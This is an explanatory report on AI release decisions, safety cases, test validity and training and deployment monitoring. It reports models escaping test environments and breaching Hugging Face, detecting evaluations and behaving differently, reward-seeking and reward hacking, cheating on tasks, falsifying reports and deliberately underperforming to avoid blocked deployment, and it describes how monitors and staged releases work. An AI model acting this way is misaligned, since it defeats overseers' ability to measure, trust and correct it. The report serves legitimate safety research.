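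A safety case requires the team to show why it believes the model is safe, whereas an ordinary gate lets the model through unless a test finds a fault. A missing test therefore appears as a gap in the argument, and a careful reviewer of a safety case for the GPT-4o update might have asked for evidence on flattery. But this works only if somebody thinks of the hazard. If nobody had, a safety case that never mentioned flattery would have passed too.

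卜 (Bu), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review is supposed to work:

1. The training team writes the safety case, covering its alignment training, the containment of the model and the monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
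3. Senior leaders review both. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If a new problem undermines the safety case later, such as a security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case, and the company considers this in performance reviews.

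Letting any one reviewer veto a run stops more unsafe runs than requiring a majority, but it also stops more safe ones. Suppose each of three reviewers would independently spot half of the unsafe runs and wrongly object to 5% of the safe ones. Individual vetoes would stop 87.5% of unsafe runs and 14% of safe ones, compared with 50% and under 1% for a majority vote. In practice, all three read the same documents and work for the same company, so their judgments aren't independent and the veto will add less than this. The dissent report may be worth more, because it gives the reviewers something different to read.

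OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration and says it will be hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. According to 卜, the company is still putting the guidelines into practice internally. Nobody outside OpenAI has yet seen a safety case stop a run.

### The company or an outside assessor

The best argument for leaving the decision with the company is that it can act quickly on weak evidence. OpenAI stopped Astra over two poor results, without having to prove to a regulator or a court that the model would cause harm. It also had the scores, the transcripts and the people who understood them.

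Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision, but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. The company has strong financial reasons to keep the best model on the market, and it cancelled this one the day before its annual developer event. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Competitors who are further behind have even more reason to take risks. Some people will suspect that OpenAI cancelled the model to attract interest, but Jackson points out that investors have been reacting badly to safety worries.

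There is some direct evidence of commercial pressure. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* report in The Straits Times, two employees emailed executives about inadequate security months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The warning was about test security, not a failed release test, but the executives who set it aside ran the company that decides on releases.

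Outside testers already examine many models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. However, the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. It depends on their goodwill, so it has a reason to soften its criticism to keep its access. In the terms used here, its results are tracked unless the company chooses to treat them as a gate.

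GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, proposes in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that independent evaluators get roughly the access of an employee, including to internal systems, staff and documents. Outside testers can measure how often a model deceives people, but they can't tell whether the team set its threshold before or after seeing the score. An embedded evaluator could check that quickly. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

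An embedded assessor can see a bad decision and report it, perhaps months later in a quarterly report, but has no authority to stop the company from releasing the model. Embedded assessment also depends on employees who feel free to talk. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before. One had been the technical contact for METR during an incident investigation, and another had helped to lead the safety-case programme. They argue that conduct considered normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal, and that the remaining staff no longer know where the limits are. Their account is one side of a dispute, but a fear of talking to outsiders would weaken embedded assessment whatever the reasons for the dismissals.

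### Waiting periods

A fixed wait before internal deployment avoids arguments over what a test score means. The LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a detailed version. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a checkpoint's exact weights. For a set number of days, staff may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, since some faults take longer to appear in more capable models.

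The rule covers a family of models once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Developers who wrongly declare a model exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision. Many laboratories could copy this explicit exception rule in their own policies.

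The post would let developers train the next checkpoint during the wait, partly because a ban would lead them to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Continued training also limits how much the wait slows research. If a company produces a new checkpoint every week and waits 60 days, the newest model its researchers can use is always between 60 and 67 days old, and they still get a new one every week.

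Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to develop its successors. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, and a 14-day wait by about four weeks. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other.

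Delaying a release reveals only the faults that testing during the delay can detect. GPT-4o's sycophancy became obvious after about three days of public use, but a longer delay with the same tests would probably not have revealed it. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) therefore proposes that the public should have a model for at least 90 days before the company may use it to build the next one. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarizes the reasoning: if a company can't be confident that a model is safe to release, it certainly shouldn't let the model design its successor, which is riskier than releasing it.

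That argument holds only if the two risks lie on a single scale, and they may not. A model might be too dangerous to release to the public because it can explain how to make a weapon, yet safe to give to a few researchers who want help with code. Patel's rule would also put everyone involved in the release gate under more pressure to let the model through, because the company would lose research progress as well as sales if they blocked a public release.

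### Legal duties

Existing law mostly requires companies to describe their gates. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes large developers publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them and notify the state of serious incidents. Developers don't need the state's permission to release a model. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, argues that how California implements it will matter well beyond the state. The EU's AI Act is stronger on paper because it lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

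Governments also intervene without such a law. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). A request like this has authority in practice, but it comes with no public claim or threshold, and outsiders can't check whether the next company gets the same treatment.

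Amodei wants the US government to be able to block a model's public release, internal use or training if any of these presents an unacceptable risk. He proposes a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on blocking particular models. Computing power is easier to measure than risk, but limiting it would not address a fault like GPT-4o's.

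The companies and agencies closest to testing are more cautious about legal requirements. OpenAI wants to work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and to reach international agreement on when development should slow or stop. The AI Security Institute says it isn't seeking to mandate anything, though its best practice could later inform formal standards. Legal thresholds are slow to change, which is one good reason for caution. A law written in early 2025 would probably have listed tests for weapons and cyberattacks and left out sycophancy, as OpenAI did.

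A more modest law would avoid that problem. It could let the developer choose the tests but require it to file its claims and thresholds with an outside assessor before testing, and to report every exception within days. A company could still set a low threshold, but the filing would show whether it chose that threshold before or after seeing the scores. This would have settled the question for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, and it would also settle it for a model that a less careful company decides to release.

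## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

A developer can register its release thresholds in advance, keep to them, and still release a bad model if the test scores poorly predict how the model behaves in use. A test's validity is how well its score predicts that behaviour. A precise test isn't necessarily valid. For example, a test with a million prompts can measure a failure rate of 2% with almost no margin of error, while users encounter the failure 10% of the time.

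Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what a safety test measured and which claims that supports, as a biologist would of an experiment. If a model can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols, that isn't direct evidence that it can help a person whose own experiment has failed. The test may be sound, and the mistake is in inferring the broader claim from the score.

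A test can also be valid for one decision but not another. A team deciding on a release may only need to know whether a fault will become more or less common. To predict how many users the fault will affect, the team needs the actual rate, which is much harder to get.

### Three ways to lose the link

Test prompts may differ from real traffic. Suppose model A fails on 20% of hard prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones, while model B fails on 10% and 0.3%. On a test of only hard prompts, B looks twice as safe. But if one real prompt in 1,000 is hard, A fails on 0.12% of traffic and B on 0.31%, so B fails about 2.6 times as often in use.

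The model may also detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. This can distort a score even if the prompts cover the right subjects.

Finally, training can raise the score without improving the behaviour, as the synthetic practice data in *Tülu 3* did with IFEval. Cheating can also raise the score. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the model's result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated those attempts. A model that solves 50 of 100 tasks as intended and passes 15 more by cheating scores 65% if the cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 59% if the evaluator drops those 15 tasks.

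### OpenAI's three kinds of measurement

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) divides the company's methods into static evals (fixed tests for known risks), monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing.

Fixed tests are repeatable, and they can cover dangerous situations that are too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary traffic. But they only measure what somebody thought to test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) adds that such tests use a deliberately distorted selection of prompts and that models can often tell they are being tested. OpenAI points out that many of its own fixed tests use prompts from production traffic.

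Fixed tests also become outdated as models change. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught the failures of the long-running model that the company had to withdraw from internal use in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), tests designed for shorter tasks may miss what a model does when it keeps working at an obstacle for hours.

In adversarial auditing, a person or another model searches for situations in which the model misbehaves. One confirmed case proves that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it happens, because the auditor went looking for it. An audit that finds nothing may only mean that the auditor was weak or had a small budget.

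Some evidence suggests that hand-picked failures are poor predictors of how often a model misbehaves in use. OpenAI's system cards report results on "Challenging Prompts", production prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues used changes in those results to predict whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common after a release. The predictions were right in 7 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, about as often as chance. A live audit differs from this fixed set of prompts, but it also selects for failures, so its results probably shouldn't be read as forecasts either.

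Monitoring shows how the model behaves in actual use, which removes most doubts about realism, but it can't begin until the model is deployed. Simulated deployment, which OpenAI groups with monitoring, is meant to provide similar evidence before release.

Transluce, an outside organisation, is now examining how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes the six-week on-site review.

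### Simulated deployment, step by step

The method of Williams and colleagues has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. Cut each one off just after a user's message.
2. Have the candidate write the next answer, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
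4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and have a model grade the answers. The share with a fault is the predicted rate after release.
5. If the candidate is released, apply the same grading to its real conversations and compare.

For example, if 12 of 100,000 regenerated answers misstate what the model did with a tool, the predicted rate is 12 per 100,000. Testers do not have to invent prompts that provoke the fault, because users have already supplied them.

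The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, excluding business customers, developers' own software and chats with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and froze the predictions before looking at the matching production data. These were not strictly pre-release forecasts, because they included a change to the method made after GPT-5.4 came out. The predictions for earlier models were retrospective.

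Across 60 combinations of fault and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how accurate the predictions were, because some faults are about a hundred times as common as others, and a method that only told common faults from rare ones would also correlate well. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

Simulated deployment did better at predicting whether a fault's rate would rise or fall. It was right in 12 of the 13 cases where Challenging Prompts did little better than chance. Across all tracked faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right 84% of the time.

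Williams and colleagues also compared the GPT-5.4 predictions from simulated deployment with those from two simpler methods. The table shows the number of faults for which simulated deployment came closer to the real rate.

| Compared with | All faults | Rate changed by 1.5 times or more | Rate changed by less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assuming the last model's rate | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |
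| An estimate from Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

A preregistered test found no evidence that simulated deployment was more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's fault rates would stay the same (p = 0.66). The simulation did better for faults whose rates changed a lot, but nobody knows which faults those are until after the release. A reasonable way to use it would be to start from the previous model's rates and investigate any fault for which the simulation predicts a large rise.

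The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A gate with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have let the model through on the predicted rate. However, the behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the search in step 3 would have found it before that release. It was the only significant new fault in the period, so this result rests on one case.

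To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in its own production conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment, which accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was a difference in how it generated the answers, which it has since corrected.

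Software agents are harder to test because they read files, run commands and send network requests. Testers can't restore every outside system to its earlier state, and letting an untested model act on live systems would be reckless. So Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. A judge model then tried to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of this help, the judge chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so a different judge might do better.

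Outsiders without access to a company's logs can use public conversations instead. The team tried WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. When predicting which of two models would do worse, predictions based on WildChat were correct 63.9% of the time. That is accurate enough for a rough comparison between companies, but not for setting a release threshold.

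Simulated conversations are unlikely to reveal very rare failures. As OpenAI explains in its account of the WildChat work, a fault must have a true rate of about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000, to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Developers still need targeted tests and audits to find such faults.

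### How often models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a full conversation and asked whether it was a test. They also used a monitor to check whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentioned an alignment test. They used a second monitor to check for "metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario.

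| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Scheming here means secretly working against the developer's intentions. The first row measures what the model can recognise when asked, which overstates how often that recognition plays any part in an answer. The other rows miss whatever the model leaves out of its written reasoning. On all three measures, simulated deployment looks much more like real use than the traditional tests do.

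Some of this awareness develops in training that isn't aimed at alignment. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined the o3 model during part of a reinforcement learning run meant to improve capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers whose reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, although metagaming in general increased on both kinds of test. The rise also occurred in a scenario where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. The model may have learned that working out how a task is scored helps to earn reward.

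Newer models seem to recognise more often that they are being tested. According to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a commentary by the head of a consulting firm, OpenAI reported in December that each new generation of its models shows more evaluation awareness. A new model can recognise a test that its predecessor took for real use, so a lower failure rate may partly reflect a less valid test.

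### How far recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic tested this for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to a FAR.AI talk about the system card, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researchers found internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including some related to fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test, but it isn't conclusive, because suppressing a feature can disturb other things that the model uses it for.

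Test scores can also understate how well a model behaves in use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how often agents responded properly to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during long tasks, both in tests and in comparable real use. All six OpenAI models did worse in the tests.

They attribute the gaps to the models guessing wrongly what each test was for. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. In an experiment, telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. SEIKOURI reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told the test was about respecting warnings, and 18% when told it was about resisting prompt injection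 (hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads).

The 74-point difference shows how large an effect a stated objective can have. It doesn't measure the usual gap between tests and real use, where nobody states an objective. It also makes it much less useful to count how often a model suspects a test, since two models with the same count may have drawn opposite conclusions about what the examiner wants.

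### What a low failure rate still supports

Let s be the share of real conversations in which the model suspects a test. Then

real failure rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

In real use s is tiny, so nearly everything depends on the second rate. A recognisable test mostly measures the first.

Suppose a model's reasoning shows suspicion of being tested on 900 of 1,000 test prompts, and the model fails on none of those but on five of the other 100. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, but the better estimate for real use is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 1.6% to 11.3%. If it had failed on none of the 1,000 prompts, the usual upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.3% based on all the prompts, but about 3% based only on the 100 without suspicion.

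Even the corrected figure is uncertain. The model may have identified some prompts as possible tests without writing this down, and the prompts it did not flag may have been easier. Comparing a realistic and an obviously artificial version of each prompt would control for the difference in difficulty.

A low failure rate on a test that the model can recognise as a test shows that it can behave acceptably in that kind of situation, so if the fault appears there later, inability is unlikely to be the reason. A low rate is also fair evidence about real use in which the model expects someone to check its work. It can't show how the model behaves when it expects no check, and given Hsu and Arnesen's results, a team can't even assume that real use will be worse.

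### Serving the grader instead of the user

Reward-seeking is one reason a model's behaviour might depend on what a test is for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model during training, the scoring program in a test or a monitor after release. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

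Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the developer didn't intend. A model can reward hack out of a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without any notion of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as it thinks good behaviour earns reward, so ordinary tests have trouble detecting it.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to change a model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behaviour followed. Stating the belief in the prompt isn't reliable because models may distrust what they read there. So the researchers fine-tuned models on invented news articles, papers and textbooks that treat the belief as fact. They made two copies of each model:

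- copy 1 learns that the grader rewards one way of writing Python (list comprehensions) and that OpenAI's leadership prefers another (for-loops);
- copy 2 learns the reverse.

The grader gap is the rate at which copy 1 uses list comprehensions minus the rate at which copy 2 does. If copy 1 uses them 80% of the time and copy 2 uses them 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the leadership and zero for one that kept to its own habits.

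Two copies are needed because one would leave other explanations open. A model that has read hundreds of documents about list comprehensions may use them more just because it has seen them mentioned so often, or because it infers that users want them. Both copies read about both styles, so the effect of exposure should largely cancel. Giving the leadership or the user the opposite preference makes the inference about users less likely.

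On three matters of coding style, the gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints of an o3 training run without safety training. When the researchers set other authorities against each other, such as users against leadership, the gaps stayed near zero. So the growth wasn't simply due to the model becoming better at learning from documents or more obedient to everyone.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. In another, it faces a penalty unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it had learned that the grader rewards honesty or rewards finishing the task. The early checkpoint's honesty depended on this much less.

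To check the measure, the team applied it to models with known tendencies. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less in a weaker reward hacker built on Kimi K2.5. On short Python tasks, models trained to please the user, the grader or the leadership each showed the largest gap for the authority they were trained to please.

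The 33-point gap in the ordinary model may mean that the model was already somewhat reward-seeking, or that documents about graders are more convincing than documents about company leadership, or seem more relevant to coding. Changes in the gap during training are therefore better evidence than its size. But reinforcement learning might also make a model better at absorbing facts about graders in particular, and the comparisons between other authorities wouldn't reveal that. The results come from unfinished checkpoints, so they don't show how strongly the released o3 seeks reward.

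Højmark and colleagues cite two related findings from Anthropic, neither of which measures reward-seeking directly. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes. The system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly tracked whether its training environment could be exploited, and that this could affect its behaviour.

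### What to do after a failed test

When a candidate fails a test, adding the failed examples to the training data will almost certainly improve its score. But a reward-seeking model may learn only what the test's grader rewards, and the test would then no longer detect the problem it had caught.

In the scenario about falsifying reports, misbehaviour by OpenAI's o3 fell from 95.2% at the late checkpoint to 0.7% in the released model, after safety training. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance from 1.7% to 10.8%. Penalising the reasoning itself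 is risky because it may remove the evidence of metagaming without removing the tendency.

Before retraining a model, a team should find out whether the failure also happens outside the test. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study behaved better in real use than in the test, and training them on the failed examples might mainly have taught them what the test was about. Regenerating answers in real conversations is a good check if the failure is common enough to appear there.

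If the fault is real, the next step is to look for its cause. OpenAI found that its long-running model became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. It trained that ability directly, and the model then stayed within its instructions for longer. The company also built new tests from the incidents, and reports that improving on these led to safer behaviour in production. This is the best evidence that work on failed cases can carry over to real use, but the size of the benefit is unknown because OpenAI published no failure rates and changed the monitoring at the same time as the model.

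The repaired model then needs a sealed test, which is one that nobody used during the repair. This test should cover the same fault in a different setting, with different wording and a different scoring method. If the original test concerned safety logs in a factory, the sealed one might concern a disappointing result in a long conversation about sales figures. Here are invented failure rates for two possible repairs.

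| Test | Before | After training on the failed examples | After fixing the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original test | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| New prompts of the same form | 20% | 2% | 5% |
| Sealed test of a different form | 20% | 16% | 6% |

The wrong repair scores better on both the original test and new prompts of the same form. On a sealed test of 200 prompts, however, the model would fail about 32 with that repair and about 12 with the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The two repairs can be combined, and varied examples of the fault may be part of fixing its cause. For a serious fault, though, it makes sense to accept the higher score on the original test only if the sealed test score improves as well.

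This advice rests on reasoning about how the tests work, not on an experiment comparing the two repairs in a production model. A sealed test can also fail, because a model that recognises every kind of test will pass it too. Each sealed test gives only one clean result, so a developer needs several for each serious fault, preferably written by people who haven't seen the original test.

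## Monitoring during training and after release

A sealed test covers only the situations its writers imagined, so developers also monitor the model while it trains and while people use it. During training, they can read any of the model's answers and have to decide whether to continue the run. After release, there are millions of real conversations, but developers may be allowed to read very few of them, and they have to decide whether to roll the model back to an earlier version.

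### What each training signal reveals

| Signal | What it reveals | What it can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | whether the model is learning what the reward pays for | whether people would like the answers |
| KL divergence from the reference model | how far the model has moved | whether it moved in a good direction |
| Answer length | padding, or answers that hit the length limit | exploits that leave length alone |
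| Output diversity | a collapse onto a few phrases or formats | a varied set of bad answers |
| Sampled transcripts | faults that nobody has thought to count | faults too rare to appear in the sample |

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes reward and KL as the standard dashboard and points out that the two together don't reveal overoptimization. Reward rises because training optimizes it, and KL stays within the limit the team set. The team also needs a score that training doesn't optimize, such as the win rate from a judge unrelated to the reward model. These invented numbers show the pattern to look for, with win rates measured against the starting model.

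| Step | Reward | Independent win rate | KL | Mean length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0 | 50% | 0 | 310 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 56% | 3 | 330 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 60% | 6 | 360 |
| 300 | 1.9 | 60% | 9 | 450 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 57% | 12 | 590 |

Between steps 200 and 300, the reward rises by 0.5 and answers get 25% longer, but the win rate does not change. A single flat win-rate reading could be noise, but it is a good reason to pause and read the highest-scoring answers, checking whether the extra text is padding.

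Verma saw the same thing in a small search agent. Its reward was the sum of five parts: correctness, use of the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that answers were being cut off and doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. Changing the limit did not change the reward, so the model could still earn points for tidy searching whether or not its answer was right.

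When a judge supplies the reward, a model can also get a high score by making claims that its answer doesn't support. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model judge marked answers to science questions against a rubric. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of one model's answers, many of which claimed to meet the rubric without supplying the content. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers under an instruction to give no credit for bare claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, an average loss of about 0.57 per flagged answer. In the same test, the score of a second model, which had started from on-policy distillation instead of SFT, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The study regraded only flagged answers, so the comparison depends partly on how well the phrase search worked, but the search is unlikely to explain such a large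 fall.

A model's performance can decline without a warning sign in KL divergence. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a run whose score on 81 validation prompts peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and dropped to 0.629 by step 45. KL stayed bounded throughout, format compliance was stable, and length showed no steady trend, but entropy fell along with the score. The training score also declined, so this looks more like a general collapse than the model exploiting the training reward.

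*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a reward model to write critiques like those people had written, and the length of its output revealed a problem. When rewarded for covering the points people had made, the model wrote far too many critiques. Under a more balanced measure, it kept repeating the same critique, and its answers became extremely long. The reward for the critiques rose while the reward for reaching the right verdict fell. Telling the grader to check for repetition first fixed the problem.

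### Where to set the alarms

Verma recommends setting thresholds before a run starts, and suggests intervening if entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or if KL exceeds roughly 0.5. A collapse in the spread of rewards is another warning sign, because GRPO then has no learning signal. In Verma's runs, these metrics changed 30 to 100 steps before problems were visible in the reward.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets its KL alarm at 15, thirty times higher. Different units may explain part of the gap, since a KL of 0.05 per token adds up to 15 over a 300-token answer. A threshold copied from another recipe is useful only if the software computes KL the same way. Verma's values also come from runs on one or a few GPUs, with rewards that a program could check, so a team doing preference tuning on a large model has to calibrate its own.

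If the reward rises while quality falls, the *Guide* suggests reading the 20 highest-reward answers for a shared pattern, then going back to the last checkpoint at which the win rate was still improving. It also suggests doubling or tripling the KL penalty and penalizing length. Going back probably provides most of the benefit, since Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping.

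The independent score is only useful if it covers enough prompts. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500. During RLHF, Chang and colleagues scored answers to held-out prompts every five steps and tracked their mean length. That score also came from a reward model, so it was better suited to catching overfitting to the training prompts than a weakness in the reward model.

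### When the training run itself is dangerous

A model that trains with tools can do damage long before anyone measures its quality. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, no monitoring was running on one of the company's models when it broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

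OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol models. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which review the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing by default is sensible, though up to an hour can pass between the first sign and the pause.

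### What 3,000 clean tests leave open

If a fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 answers, a test of 3,000 prompts has a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. If the released model then writes 100 million answers, the fault will appear about 10,000 times.

When n independent tests show no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

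(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Tests without a failure | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million answers at that bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 97% | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 74% | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | almost none | 0.001% | 1,000 |

The bound assumes that the prompts resemble real use and are independent, so 3,000 rewordings of one question don't count as 3,000 tests. User reports may not reveal the fault either. If 10,000 users encounter it and one in 500 reports it, the company gets 20 reports, perhaps spread over several weeks and mixed with other complaints.

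### Releasing in stages

A staged release lets a company collect far more answers before most users depend on the new model. It can begin with a shadow run, in which the company copies some live requests to the candidate while users see only the current model's answers. Unlike simulated deployment, which regenerates stored conversations offline, a shadow run also tests the real servers under real load. It can reveal slow responses, broken formatting and answers in the wrong language, but not how people react, because users don't see the candidate's answers. The company also has to disconnect or imitate the candidate's tools, or a customer may get the same email twice.

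The company next releases the model to perhaps 1% of users, a step often called a canary release. If the whole product gives 100 million answers a day, this group receives a million of them, including about 100 cases of the 1-in-10,000 fault. The company then widens the release in steps, with a minimum wait at each step, called a soak period, that helps catch faults that appear only in long or resumed sessions. The first group has to include every platform and type of hardware, because a clean result on one kind of server is no evidence about another.

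An A/B comparison randomly assigns users to the old or new model over the same period, so that a holiday or news event affects both groups. Detecting a change in a rare outcome needs a lot of traffic. For example, each group needs about 215,000 independent conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in complaints from 0.20% to 0.24% of conversations at the 5% significance level. The comparison should include some measures that training didn't reward, because the flattering GPT-4o update did well in an A/B test before it was rolled back.

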